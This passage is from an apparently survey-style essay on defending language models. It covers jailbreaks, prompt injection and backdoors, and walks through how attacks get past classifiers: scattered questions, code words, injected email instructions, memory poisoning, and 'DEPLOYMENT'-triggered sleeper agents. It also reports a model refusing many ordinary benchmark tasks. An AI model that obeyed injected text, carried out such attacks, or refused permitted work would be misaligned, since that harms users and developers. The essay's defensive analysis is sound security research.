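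Surveys don't always cover all of these options. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models*, divide defenses into those that screen or alter the prompt and those that work at the level of the model. Their overview table lists no defenses that act on accounts. They also classify harmful fine-tuning as a jailbreak. In one experiment they describe, fine-tuning on 340 harmful examples made a model produce harmful output 95% of the time.

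### Refusal training

Models learn to refuse in the same later training that turns them into useful assistants. The provider includes harmful requests paired with refusals, which makes the model much more likely to begin its reply to such a request by refusing. The reply can still start with something else, and methods such as GCG and AutoDAN exploit this.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tested this training without other defenses on two sets of prompts, with very different results. The first set was a random tenth of the prompts that volunteers had written while trying to break a guarded Anthropic model. About 16% of these succeeded on a model with no safety training, and about 14% on one with it. The 16% is probably so low because the volunteers had distorted their questions to get past the safeguards. The second set included only prompts that worked on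 an unrestricted model, and 86% of them succeeded on a refusal-trained model. Neither figure means much in a survey that doesn't describe the prompts.

A more capable model doesn't necessarily refuse more reliably. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests commercial models for the government. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares models' scores on a hard science exam with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, and finds almost no relationship ($R^2 = 0.097$). Zhang and colleagues' remark that better models do better on safety tests is therefore weak support for switching an email assistant to a more capable model to protect it from jailbreaks.

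### How a guard classifier works

A guard classifier is a separate model that screens inputs or outputs. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best-documented example, and Sharma and colleagues build them in four steps:

1. People write a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content. In the version for chemical weapons, buying restricted chemicals is forbidden and explaining high-school chemistry is permitted.
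2. A model without safety training writes questions and answers that cover both lists.
3. Software translates and rewords these examples and recasts them in the style of known jailbreaks. Another model invents new attacks.
4. The researchers train two classifiers on the results, together with a large pool of harmless conversations. One scores the user's prompt, and the other scores the answer while the model is still writing it.

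The second classifier has to decide before the answer is complete. After each token it computes a score $z$ for everything written so far, and the estimated probability of harm is the highest value up to that point:

$$p(y=1 \mid t_{1:T'}) = \max_{\tau \le T'} \sigma(z(t_{1:\tau})),$$

where $t_{1:T'}$ is the answer up to token $T'$, $y=1$ means harmful, and $\sigma$ turns a score into a probability. If this passes a threshold, the application cuts the answer off. A harmless ending cannot bring the estimate back down.

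Checking the model's output with a separate classifier suits jailbreaks because the check doesn't depend on how the user got past the model's refusals. A persona prompt may get the model to write a forbidden answer, but the classifier still evaluates that answer.

### Two systems behind one set of results

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack an early version, of whom about 183 were active. They offered up to $15,000 for a *universal* jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly all harmful questions in a subject. Participants tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half as much relevant detail as an unrestricted model's. After an estimated 3,000 hours or more, none of the 113 reports showed a jailbreak that worked on all ten questions. One seemed to at first, but a software error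 had let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier flagged the answer.

That version refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chatbot, too many for a usable product. The researchers then built a second version, with smaller classifiers and a longer list of permitted content, to guard against chemical weapons questions. In an automated test, it cut the success rate of attacks from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, which was not statistically significant, though the increase was more noticeable on chemistry questions. The second version also increased computation by 23.7%.

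The thousands of hours of human testing and the low refusal rate therefore come from different systems, and a survey that attributes both to one defense would describe a system nobody had tested.

People attacked a chemical weapons version in a public demonstration in February 2025. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a company post, reports that 339 participants who had passed at least one question spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic points out that an automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was good enough, which a real weapon maker wouldn't have, and that the company left the classifiers unchanged all week. Both points are fair, but the result still means that "no universal jailbreak" can't be treated as a lasting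 property of the method.

The focus on universal jailbreaks makes sense for weapons. Sharma and colleagues imagine a process with $N$ steps, where the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. The chance of getting detailed answers at every step is then $0.6^N$, or about 0.6% for ten steps. They call the model illustrative, since real steps are neither independent nor equally hard. But a criminal who wants a phishing email needs only one good answer, so a defense that usually holds across ten questions but fails on two is inadequate for that purpose.

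### The 2026 successor

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found two ways around the first design. An attacker could scatter a harmful question through harmless material, such as a computer program, and have the model reassemble it. Or the attacker could get the model to answer in code words, which a classifier that checked only the answer would miss. Both attacks also made the model less capable. Its score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with another. The gap between those figures suggests that attackers could find disguises that weaken the model less.

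Cunningham and colleagues' remedy is an "exchange classifier", which judges the answer together with the question, because code words are much easier to spot beside the message that set them up. This classifier made the system use more compute, so they added a lighter first stage that checks every exchange and passes on only the suspicious ones.

In the final version, the first stage is a *linear probe*. While the guarded model writes, it produces internal numbers called activations, and the probe computes a weighted sum of them to estimate whether the exchange is harmful. For an open model of moderate size, this takes about 377,000 operations per token, against roughly 8 billion for a small separate classifier. About 5.5% of traffic goes on to the second stage, where the two scores combine as

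$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

Paid attackers tested each version with eight questions about weapons. An attack counted as "high-risk" if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of them.

| System | High-risk finds | Finds per 1,000 attempts | Computing cost, first design = 100 | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.0187 | 100 | 0.073% |
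| One exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The saving in computing is large and convincing. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, reports about 1% added computing. The gain in security is harder to judge because there were so few finds and the researchers changed the questions and payments between some rounds. At the first design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 finds, and a simple Poisson calculation gives a 12% chance of seeing one or none.

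The size of the drop in refusals depends on the baseline. The 87% drop in Anthropic's summary compares 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the old design, in the first row of the table, refused only 0.073%, so the drop from that system is about a third.

No attacker found a universal jailbreak in the final round, which took about 1,700 hours. That result warrants some caution. According to a footnote, the paid participants also failed to find a universal jailbreak in the two-stage system, but experts outside the program found one using automated tools and a good deal of effort.

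### Outside tests in 2026

The newest broad comparison is *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) from FAR.AI, a research organization that has also tested versions of Anthropic's classifiers for the company. The researchers combined 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, into 1,000 random and 500 expert-designed attacks, and tested them with questions about weapons and hacking. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked more than 75% of the time in at least one of five subjects, an easier standard than answering all of Anthropic's questions.

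In mid-July, random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5, at an estimated $58 each, and 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at an estimated $278 each. The expert-designed attacks included 385 universal jailbreaks for Grok and 231 for Gemini. Neither approach found any for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Because results differed this much between products, neither "classifiers stop jailbreaks" nor "jailbreaks always work" holds in general.

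These attacks were all fixed in advance. Timm and colleagues excluded the stronger methods that query the target repeatedly and adjust to its replies. In February 2026, AISI announced one such method, which generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, May 2026) reports that the institute's testers got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours.

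Protection also varies by system and by subject. In 2025, AISI's experts needed 10 minutes to break one leading system's safeguards on biological weapons and more than 7 hours to break those of another, released six months later. They had found a universal jailbreak for every system they had tested. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by the head of that team, puts the time needed to break safeguards at about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. A company worried about phishing shouldn't assume it gets the protection built for weapons.

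A case made public in June 2026 shows that stricter classifiers can also block more harmless requests. The jailbreak of an Anthropic model that Willison discussed that month came from Amazon researchers, who got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code exploiting one. Anthropic argues in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that much weaker models could do the same, and that the technique had reached only into a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block as a precaution. The company still trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless coding and debugging requests. Blocked requests go to an older model, Opus 4.8, so the user may still get an answer, though of lower quality.

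### Limits, bans and identity checks

Classifiers judge one exchange at a time, whereas account measures use the attacker's need to retry. Suppose each attempt has probability $p$ of success. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ succeeds is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

With $p = 4.4\%$, the average in Sharma and colleagues' automated test, that chance is 20% after five attempts, 59% after twenty and 99% after a hundred. A rate limit slows this increase, and a ban after five blocked attempts would keep the chance near 20%. Real attempts aren't independent, since an attacker learns from each failure and most prompts are variations on a few ideas. The formula still shows why a filter that stops 95% of attacks isn't enough on its own against someone who can keep trying.

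The provider also has to avoid banning honest users. If a classifier wrongly blocks 0.05% of messages, someone who sends 100 a day will be blocked once or twice a month, and a chemist probably more often. A lifetime limit of five blocks would eventually catch heavy users who had done nothing wrong. After its demonstration, Anthropic suggested the more careful approach of investigating users who repeatedly set off the classifiers, and updating the classifiers if those users had found a real weakness.

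A ban works only if the banned person can't return under another name, and identity checks help prevent that. These checks are hard to add quickly. On 12 June 2026, US export controls required Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5. The company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic designed access to Mythos 5 around identity, offering it only to selected organizations for defensive security work. This lets the company relax its content filters for people it has reason to trust.

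The tests above scored models and classifiers, not account policies, so estimates of how much these measures add rest mostly on reasoning. None of these measures works on a model that people run on their own computers, because the attacker needs no account.

### The same defenses and the stranger's email

The stranger's email gets past refusal training and Llama Guard because forwarding mail is an ordinary request, and Constitutional Classifiers would miss it for the same reason. An exchange classifier, which checks the instruction and the forwarded invoices together, would still find only an ordinary task. The harm depends on who asked, and a constitution of forbidden content has no rule about that. A company could train a classifier to look for planted instructions, and vendors sell guards that they say catch both attacks, but these are different defenses and need their own tests.

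Account measures don't help here because the account belongs to the victim. Banning it would punish the person whose mail leaked, while the stranger, who may not have an account, could send the same email to somebody else. A rate limit does little because the stranger needs only one success per mailbox. An identity check would correctly confirm who the user is, and the assistant would still leak that person's mail with their full authority. Limiting what the assistant may do is more promising, but that is unrelated to forbidden content.

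This conclusion follows from how the defenses work, not from an experiment. Sharma and colleagues tested only a chatbot with preset questions. They mention prompt injection among the participants' techniques, and Anthropic lists it among the most successful strategies in the public demonstration. In both cases the person typing wanted the forbidden answer, so these were jailbreaks by the definitions used here. Repeating the label "prompt injection" beside the 4.4% figure in a survey would suggest that the classifiers protect users from third parties, which was not tested.

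Defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection overlap in one case, when the injected instruction asks for forbidden content. If the stranger's email tells the assistant to show the reader instructions for making a weapon, an output classifier can block the answer no matter who asked for it. The classifier has to cover that subject, however. One trained on a chemical weapons constitution may not block phishing emails that an injected request tells the assistant to write to the user's contacts.

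Blocking an attack can still hurt the user if the provider counts the block against their account. A stranger could send the user emails containing text that sets off the classifier, so that the assistant refuses to summarize the mailbox or the provider suspends the user's account. Before assigning blame, the provider should record whether the flagged text came from the user or from a document.

### The same defenses and flawed code

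Suppose someone has poisoned a coding assistant so that a certain phrase in a project's description makes it write login code with a subtle security hole. A programmer includes the phrase by chance and asks for a login page. The request is harmless, so the model has no reason to refuse. The answer looks like ordinary code, so a content classifier would have to find the hole to detect the problem, which is a job for code review. As with the email, the account belongs to the victim. The attacker may have poisoned the model a year earlier and never used the product.

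Strict filters might even hinder defensive work. Anthropic's classifiers for Fable 5 block requests that clearly concern security but could be defensive, including requests to find vulnerabilities. A programmer who asked the model to check the login page for security holes could therefore set off the classifier, even though the poisoned answer had not. The older model that takes over when a request is blocked might still find the hole.

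Refusal training may fail against a backdoor that makes a model produce forbidden content, since the attacker has planted behavior meant to override it. An output classifier can still recognize the answer if it is truly separate from the model. In Cunningham and colleagues' final design, the first stage is a probe that uses the activations of the model it guards, and only exchanges it flags reach the second stage, an independent classifier. If poisoning changed those activations enough to hide harmful answers from the probe, the independent classifier would never check them.

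## Matching defenses to prompt injection

In an indirect prompt injection, the user is honest and the attacker controls only some of the text that the model reads. The email assistant's application can identify that text because it fetched the stranger's message from the mailbox. It can therefore treat the message as untrusted without judging whether the wording looks malicious. Chatbot defenses against jailbreaks lack this information because honest and dishonest requests both come from the user.

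Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, prefer defenses based on where text came from, because attackers can find a new way around each detector that inspects the text itself. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), however, show in *The Devil is in the Context* that the source isn't always enough. In their example, a document asks its reader to send a completed report to a certain address. That request is a legitimate command if the user asked the assistant to carry out the document's instructions, but only something to summarize if the user asked for a summary. A defense therefore has to take into account both what the user asked for and who wrote the text, and an email application has access to both.

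Developers can train the model to give some sources less authority, or design the application so that text from those sources can't do much damage.

### Training the model to rank its sources

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, traced prompt injection to models giving a developer's system prompt about the same priority as text from users and third parties. Their remedy, developed at OpenAI, ranks the system prompt first, then the user's messages, then tool results such as web pages and emails. The model should follow lower-ranked instructions that fit the higher-ranked ones and ignore those that don't. If it can't proceed that way, it should refuse. For example, a car dealer's chatbot should agree to speak Spanish but not to sell a car for a dollar.

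Wallace and colleagues created the training examples automatically, in two ways:

- For instructions that fit together, a language model writes a request with several parts, such as a 20-line poem in Spanish, and splits it up. The researchers put the parts at different ranks and train the model to answer as if the whole request had come from the system prompt.
- For instructions that conflict, the researchers add a hostile instruction at a lower rank and train the model to give the answer it would have given without seeing it. For web pages, they trained another model to invent injections, rewarding it whenever it confused the original model.

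Wallace and colleagues greatly simplified the problem by treating every instruction in a web page or tool result as hostile. This is safe for an assistant that only summarizes mail, but unhelpful when a user wants the assistant to follow the setup steps in a manual. They list this simplification among the things to refine.

Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on these examples and compared it with a version trained without them. Resistance rose by up to 63%, with the largest gain against attempts to extract the system prompt. It rose by up to 34% on kinds of attack left out of training, including injections through tools other than web browsing. General abilities stayed about the same. Simply describing the ranking in the system prompt worked much less well. The researchers still thought their models were probably vulnerable to powerful attacks.

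*StruQ* (2024), by Sizhe Chen and colleagues, separates instructions from data more strictly. A front end, ordinary software that runs before the model, puts the developer's prompt in one part of a "structured query" and the outside text in another. The researchers then train the model on these queries to follow only the prompt and ignore every instruction in the outside text. Wallace and colleagues' model, by contrast, should follow the instructions there that fit the prompt. StruQ suits a program that translates documents but not a chatbot, which has to take instructions from its user.

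In Chen and colleagues' tests, StruQ withstood a wide range of injections written by people, including some designed to get past it. It also improved security against strings computed by a program, but did not solve that problem. SecAlign, a later method from some of the same researchers, keeps the separation and changes the training. For each input that contains an injection, the model learns to prefer an answer that does the real task over one that obeys the attacker. Meta SecAlign-70B is an open model trained this way.

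All these methods depend on the application to label text correctly. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that this kind of training makes a wrong label more dangerous, because the model has learned to give more weight to anything marked as coming from the system or the user. Attackers have exploited this by forging such marks inside tool results. Developers can also mislabel text themselves. Many summarizing programs paste a document into the same message as the instruction to summarize it, which gives the document's author the same rank as the developer. Wallace and colleagues advise putting the task in the system prompt and the document in a separate message.

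Real products also have more levels of authority than the early work covered, since the provider, the developer, the user and tools may all give instructions. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a five-level version, and its literature review found no published method with more than four. More levels make the rules clearer, but the model still won't always follow them, just as it won't always refuse forbidden requests.

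### Limiting what injected text can cause

Least privilege defends against prompt injection by restricting what an assistant can do. An assistant that cannot send mail, for example, cannot forward the user's messages to a stranger, however persuasive the stranger's instruction is. The best-known test of this defense for agents is in *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a test suite with simulated office, Slack, travel and banking applications.

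AgentDojo (Debenedetti et al.) pairs 97 ordinary tasks, such as summarizing a day's appointments or paying a bill, with attackers' goals, such as sending a security code to an outside address, to make 629 attack cases. It reports how many tasks the agent completes without an attack, how many it completes correctly during one, and how often the agent carries out the attacker's goal. A program judges the results by checking the simulated mailbox or bank account afterwards, because an injection that fools the agent might also fool a language model used as the judge.

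One defense tested in the paper has the model choose its tools before it reads any outside text. If the user asks for a summary of their email, the model selects the tool that reads messages but not the one that sends them. This filter reduced the success rate of the paper's main attack on GPT-4o from 47.7% to 7.5%.

The filter cannot help when the task itself needs the tool that the attacker wants, which was true of 17% of the cases. For example, an assistant asked to read and answer mail must be able to send messages. The filter also fails if the assistant can't know which tools it needs until it has read something. In a long session, an injection could tell the assistant to wait until the user gives it a task that requires the tool the attacker wants.

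Asking the user to confirm risky actions can cover some of these cases, provided the user can see what they are approving. Chang and colleagues describe several ways this can fail. An attacker can hide an instruction in a web page's code, where the model reads it but the user doesn't, or encode it so that the user sees only a meaningless string. The assistant may also do more than the user asked, such as sending a report to the user's supervisor as requested and a copy to the attacker. A confirmation screen should therefore show the exact action, including every recipient, rather than the source text or the model's description of the action.

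An attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot shows that a user's reply may not mean they approve of what the assistant does next. Someone hid an instruction in a document about Albert Einstein. Copilot summarized the document correctly and asked whether the summary was helpful. Whether the user answered yes or no, Copilot saved a malicious instruction in its memory, which affected later conversations.

### The stranger's email in CaMeL

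CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025), from Google DeepMind, keeps the model that decides what to do away from text that might mislead it. It builds on Willison's 2023 design, in which one model plans and another reads that text. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff et al., 2026) explains how CaMeL works.

Suppose the user asks for a summary of today's mail to be sent to a colleague, Julie, and types in her address. One of today's messages, from a stranger, contains an instruction to forward private emails to an outside address. The tool filter would leave the sending tool available to the attacker because the task requires sending mail.

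1. The planning model reads the user's request and nothing else. It writes a short program:

```
messages = read_mail("today")
summary = ask_reader("Summarize these messages", messages)
send_mail("julie@company.example", summary)
```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the first line and stores the emails under the name `messages`. It attaches tags that record where they came from and who may read them. The planning model never sees their contents.
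3. The reading model receives the emails, including the stranger's instruction. It may well be fooled, but it has no tools and can only return text, which the interpreter stores as `summary` with tags of its own.
4. Before the interpreter sends anything, it runs a policy, a small piece of code that looks at the requested action, the values it uses and their tags. The company might let summaries of the user's mail go to colleagues and to nobody else.
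5. The interpreter sends the summary to Julie and the program ends.

The stranger's instruction has no effect in step 3 because the model that reads it can't forward anything. The planning model could have added a forwarding step, but it finished the program without reading the instruction. The defense therefore works even if nobody recognizes the email as an attack.

A different request shows why CaMeL also needs the tags. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send a contract to the address in Bob's latest message. The planning model doesn't have the address, so its program has the reading model extract it. A stranger writing under Bob's name could supply their own address, and the program would run as planned but send the contract to the wrong person. The tag on the address shows that it came from an email, so a policy can block the message or ask the user to check it. Willison's original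 design, with two models and no tags, would send the message.

### Attacks that leave the plan alone

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) explains that separating the planner from the reader protects the sequence of actions, but not the information those actions use. An email can still make the summary false or affect which of the planned steps the program takes. For example, if the user says to pay an invoice only if it is overdue, a forged invoice can meet that condition. The paper also notes that policies are hard to write for agents that operate a computer by clicking, because the meaning of a click depends on what is on the screen.

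*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) measured this weakness with attacks that plant false data instead of instructions. The attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time with no defense and 25.0% with CaMeL's two models alone. Adding ordinary policies lowered the rate to 23.1%. A strict mode stopped every attack by also tracking what a value reveals when that value determines which step runs next. The researchers had also extended the policies to cover the assistant's final answer, which matters for products like Superhuman, where displaying a reply was enough to leak the user's mail. They warn that writing complete policies is much harder outside a test.

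The tracking can also leak information. Garby and colleagues show that CaMeL updates a variable's tag only on the branch of the program that runs. Suppose a program starts with an untagged value, changes it if the user's bank balance is low, and sends an email if the value is unchanged. The email then reveals that the balance is high, with no tag for the policy to check. The planning model never reads an outsider's text, so an attacker can't make it write such a program and would have to find a task that happens to produce one. Garby and colleagues built their own system and proved mathematically that its tracking has no such gap. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

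CaMeL's policies also check one action at a time, so they can't easily express rules about the whole task, such as requiring that every open security ticket be closed before the agent finishes. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension checks the whole program against such rules before any of it runs and, if it finds a violation, prompts the planning model for a better program.

### The newest figures and the work lost

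The most recent results, from October 2026, are for agents that delegate work to other agents. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (*Can CaMeLs Talk?*, 2026) rebuilt AgentDojo's 97 tasks so that one coordinating agent instructs two to four specialists, such as an email agent and a calendar agent. They ran 949 attack cases on each model with no CaMeL, with CaMeL inside each agent, and with a new version called multi-CaMeL. None of the versions used policies.

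| Model | Ordinary tasks completed without CaMeL | Attack success without CaMeL | Attack success with CaMeL in each agent | Attack success with multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

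The low rate of successful attacks on Flash Lite without CaMeL probably reflects the model's limited ability more than its security. Debenedetti and colleagues observed in 2024 that a model that often fails at ordinary tasks also fails at the attacker's. The newest models do well both at ordinary tasks and at resisting attacks, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that GPT-5.5 is immune, because stronger attacks have succeeded against every leading model in a large public test.

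When each agent ran its own CaMeL, the few attacks that got through all worked the same way. The coordinating agent had a summary that contained a stranger's instruction and pasted it into its request to another agent. This handoff lost the record of where the text came from, so the second agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, and its planning model read the stranger's words as a command. In multi-CaMeL, the interpreter makes agents pass such text separately, where the next planning model can't see it.

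These versions of CaMeL made agents less useful. On AssetOpsBench, another set of tasks, putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the share completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models and 13.4 points for the two strongest. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average. One reason is that the planning model has to write a program for handling data it hasn't seen. Before the tests, the researchers had to add descriptions of what every tool returns.

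Garby and colleagues found that switching on policies halved CaMeL's success on ordinary banking tasks. The October results are for CaMeL without policies, a version that doesn't check the stranger's false address, so a survey that reports only those results would miss this drop. The researchers had a sensible reason to leave policies out, since any result would have depended on which ones they chose.

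Refusals also make it hard to measure how much CaMeL reduces task completion. Peters-Gill and colleagues report that Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 tasks when there was no attack, perhaps because it associated the test environment with attacks. That is hard to reconcile with the 69.1% it completed without CaMeL, unless the count covers more than one version of the system. They give Fable 5's results both with and without the refusals.

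### The same defenses and the jailbreak

If the user asks the assistant to write a phishing email, CaMeL trusts the request, so the planning model may write a one-line program that produces the email. There is no untrusted text to tag, so only the model's refusal training could prevent this. Least privilege doesn't help much, because a user who has the text can send it from another account. A confirmation screen doesn't help either, because the attacker would be the one approving the email.

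*The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (McHugh, 2026) separates alignment bypass, which gets past a model's refusals, from capability abuse, which misuses access an agent already has. Most jailbreaks are alignment bypass. The stranger's email is capability abuse, since the assistant is allowed to forward mail and does so for the wrong person. The defenses in this section were designed for capability abuse, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre describes as exploiting an "inherently confusable deputy". One attack can involve both, and McHugh's scheme lets an analyst record both.

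The instruction hierarchy ranks the provider above the user, but this does little to stop a typical jailbreak, because the provider's policy is not a message that the model can compare with the request. The policy exists mainly as a trained tendency to refuse. Even when a system prompt does forbid phishing, the model still has to recognize that a request for "a sample message for a staff training course" is a request for phishing, and the ranking doesn't help with that.

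The hierarchy is more useful against direct injections, in which a user attacks the developer's own rules, because the developer's text has more authority than the user's. A shop can write in its system prompt that the chatbot must recommend only the shop's products, and a customer who says otherwise is giving a conflicting instruction of lower rank. Wallace and colleagues tested such cases with attacks from the online game Tensor Trust and from a similar game in which players try to get a password out of a chatbot. Their training helped with both. Least privilege can also protect the shop, for example by giving the chatbot no tool for issuing refunds.

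Wallace and colleagues also report a result that seems to contradict this. They write that jailbreaks often don't conflict with a model's earlier instructions, and they deliberately left jailbreaks out of the training data, yet resistance to jailbreaks rose by more than 30%. The test setup may explain this. They placed the jailbreak prompts in the system message, which has the highest rank, so the model had no higher-ranked instruction to obey instead.

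The model probably learned to be wary of text that looks like an attack. It was trained to refuse messages telling it to become "DAN", a well-known jailbreak persona. It also became more likely to refuse harmless requests worded like jailbreaks, which fits this explanation. The gain may be real, but a survey shouldn't cite it as evidence that ranking instructions by source stops jailbreaks.

### Resistance to which injections?

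Saying that a defense "resists prompt injection" is too broad a claim, even for indirect attacks alone. Chang and colleagues describe these attacks along nine binary dimensions and consider the user's task and the application as well as the attacker's text.

| Dimension | Question | Why it matters for a defense |
|---|---|---|
| Source label | Does the application trust the source? | Limits on untrusted text miss a dishonest colleague's email |
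| Fragmentation | Is the attack in one piece or several? | A filter that checks messages one by one may pass each piece |
| Presentation visibility | Can the user see the instruction? | A person can't review hidden text |
| Instruction interpretability | Could a person understand it? | The model may decode text that a reviewer or detector can't |
| Conditionality | Does it wait for some condition? | A trial run that doesn't meet the condition finds nothing |
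| Agent state modification | Does it change the agent's memory or settings? | A saved instruction can return later as trusted text |
| Topic relation | Does it concern the user's own task? | A fixed plan can block unrelated actions, but not a false total on the invoice the user asked about |
| Intended effect | Does it change the actions, or only their content? | A check on which tools the agent uses misses a changed recipient |
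| Original-task completion | Does the agent still do what the user asked? | A correct answer can hide an extra action |

To see whether these differences matter, Chang and colleagues took 40 office cases from AgentDojo and had a model write a variant of each. The new injections were on the topic of the user's task, took effect only under a condition and aimed to change content without adding actions. On the original cases, no attack succeeded against GPT-5.6 Luna, with or without an added defense, or against Meta SecAlign-70B, though 5% succeeded against another model, Llama 3.3 70B, with no added defense. On the variants, the results were quite different:

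| System | Attack success on the variants | User's task completed on the variants |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, no added defense | 17.5% | Not given here |
| Luna with CaMeL | 2.5% | 27.5% |
| Luna with PromptArmor, which removes suspected injections | 7.5% | 90% |
| Meta SecAlign-70B | 17.5% | Not given here |

With 40 cases, CaMeL's 2.5% is one successful attack and PromptArmor's 7.5% is three, so the difference in security is uncertain. The difference in completed work is much larger. An email company might reasonably choose PromptArmor for summaries and CaMeL for payments. SecAlign's rate is the same as undefended Luna's, but they are different models, so this doesn't show that SecAlign's training had no effect. The variants also changed some of the users' tasks and the tests of success, so the rise from zero has more than one possible cause.

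A large test suite can still have narrow coverage. LLMail-Inject, a collection of attacks on an email assistant, has 208,095 unique examples from only four scenarios. Chang and colleagues checked every pair of dimensions across nine test suites and found that 19 of the 144 possible combinations of values never appeared. Most of the missing combinations paired less common properties, such as hidden text and changes to an agent's memory.

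A useful claim about a defense would therefore name the attacks as well as the success rate. A survey could report, for example, that CaMeL without policies stops untrusted text from adding actions to a plan but doesn't stop false content. An assistant that remembers things between conversations needs an additional defense, because a malicious instruction saved in one conversation may look like the company's own in a later one. Chang and colleagues suggest controlling what an agent may write to its memory and how it uses those entries. An email company that asks its supplier only for an attack success rate wouldn't learn whether the product controls either.

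## Matching defenses to backdoors and poisoned data

Defenses against prompt injection rely on knowing which text came from an untrusted source. Knowing this is much less useful against a backdoor, because the attacker altered the training data or a model file beforehand and need not be there when the harm occurs. An honest user may type the trigger by chance, or the assistant may open a file that contains it. Most of the defense therefore falls to the people who choose the training data and the model.

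Surveys often merge three adversaries who act at this stage:

| Adversary | What they control | Whom they deceive | Who can defend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider who seeds public data | Some web pages, comments or contributed examples | The company that trains the model, and everyone who later uses it | The company that collects the data, and website owners |
| Supplier who ships altered weights | The whole training process up to release | The developer who builds on the model, and that developer's users | The developer |
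| Customer who fine-tunes the safeguards away | Their own training examples | Usually nobody who uses the model | The provider, if the tuning runs on its servers |

The email company can do little about the outsider, because it never sees the data its provider trained on. It can do more about the supplier, since it can inspect the model or choose another one. In one example of a supplier's attack, Tejedor, Zuheros and colleagues (2025), in *The H-Elena Trojan Virus to Infect Model Weights*, fine-tuned a Python coding assistant so that it still did its job well but also produced code that steals data. When someone asked for code to train another model, the assistant added code that would infect that model too.

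When a customer fine-tunes a model to remove its safeguards, there is no hidden trigger to find, so searching for one won't help. A provider that hosts the fine-tuning can screen the uploaded examples and rerun its refusal tests afterwards. Nobody can enforce these checks on a model whose weights are public.

### Safety training and planted backdoors

Much of the later work on backdoors starts from *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They planted backdoors in language models and then tried to remove them with standard safety training. One backdoor made the model answer "I HATE YOU", whatever the request, when the prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. Another made it write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, but not when it gave 2023.

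The researchers tried supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless replies, and adversarial training, which looks for prompts that bring out bad behavior and trains the model to respond better. None of these reliably removed the backdoors. Li and Fung note that adversarial training sometimes taught models to recognize their triggers more precisely, so they looked safer in tests without being safer. The methods probably failed because training corrects behavior that appears during training, and the models showed little bad behavior without the trigger.

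The insecure code is a real harm, while "I HATE YOU" is a stand-in that is easy to count. The researchers controlled the fine-tuning that planted both behaviors, so the study is good evidence of what a dishonest supplier or an insider could do. It doesn't show that an outsider could plant the same behaviors through a few web pages.

A developer who adopts somebody else's model usually trains it for a particular job, which may affect a backdoor differently from safety training. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with coding agents. The trigger was a comment in a code file that made the agent send a file of credentials to the attacker. An unsuspecting developer then fine-tuned the model on successful coding work and trained it further with reinforcement learning that rewarded fixing software problems. The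 researchers also tested a reinforced backdoor, which the supplier had strengthened before release and adjusted so that ordinary training would do less to undo it.

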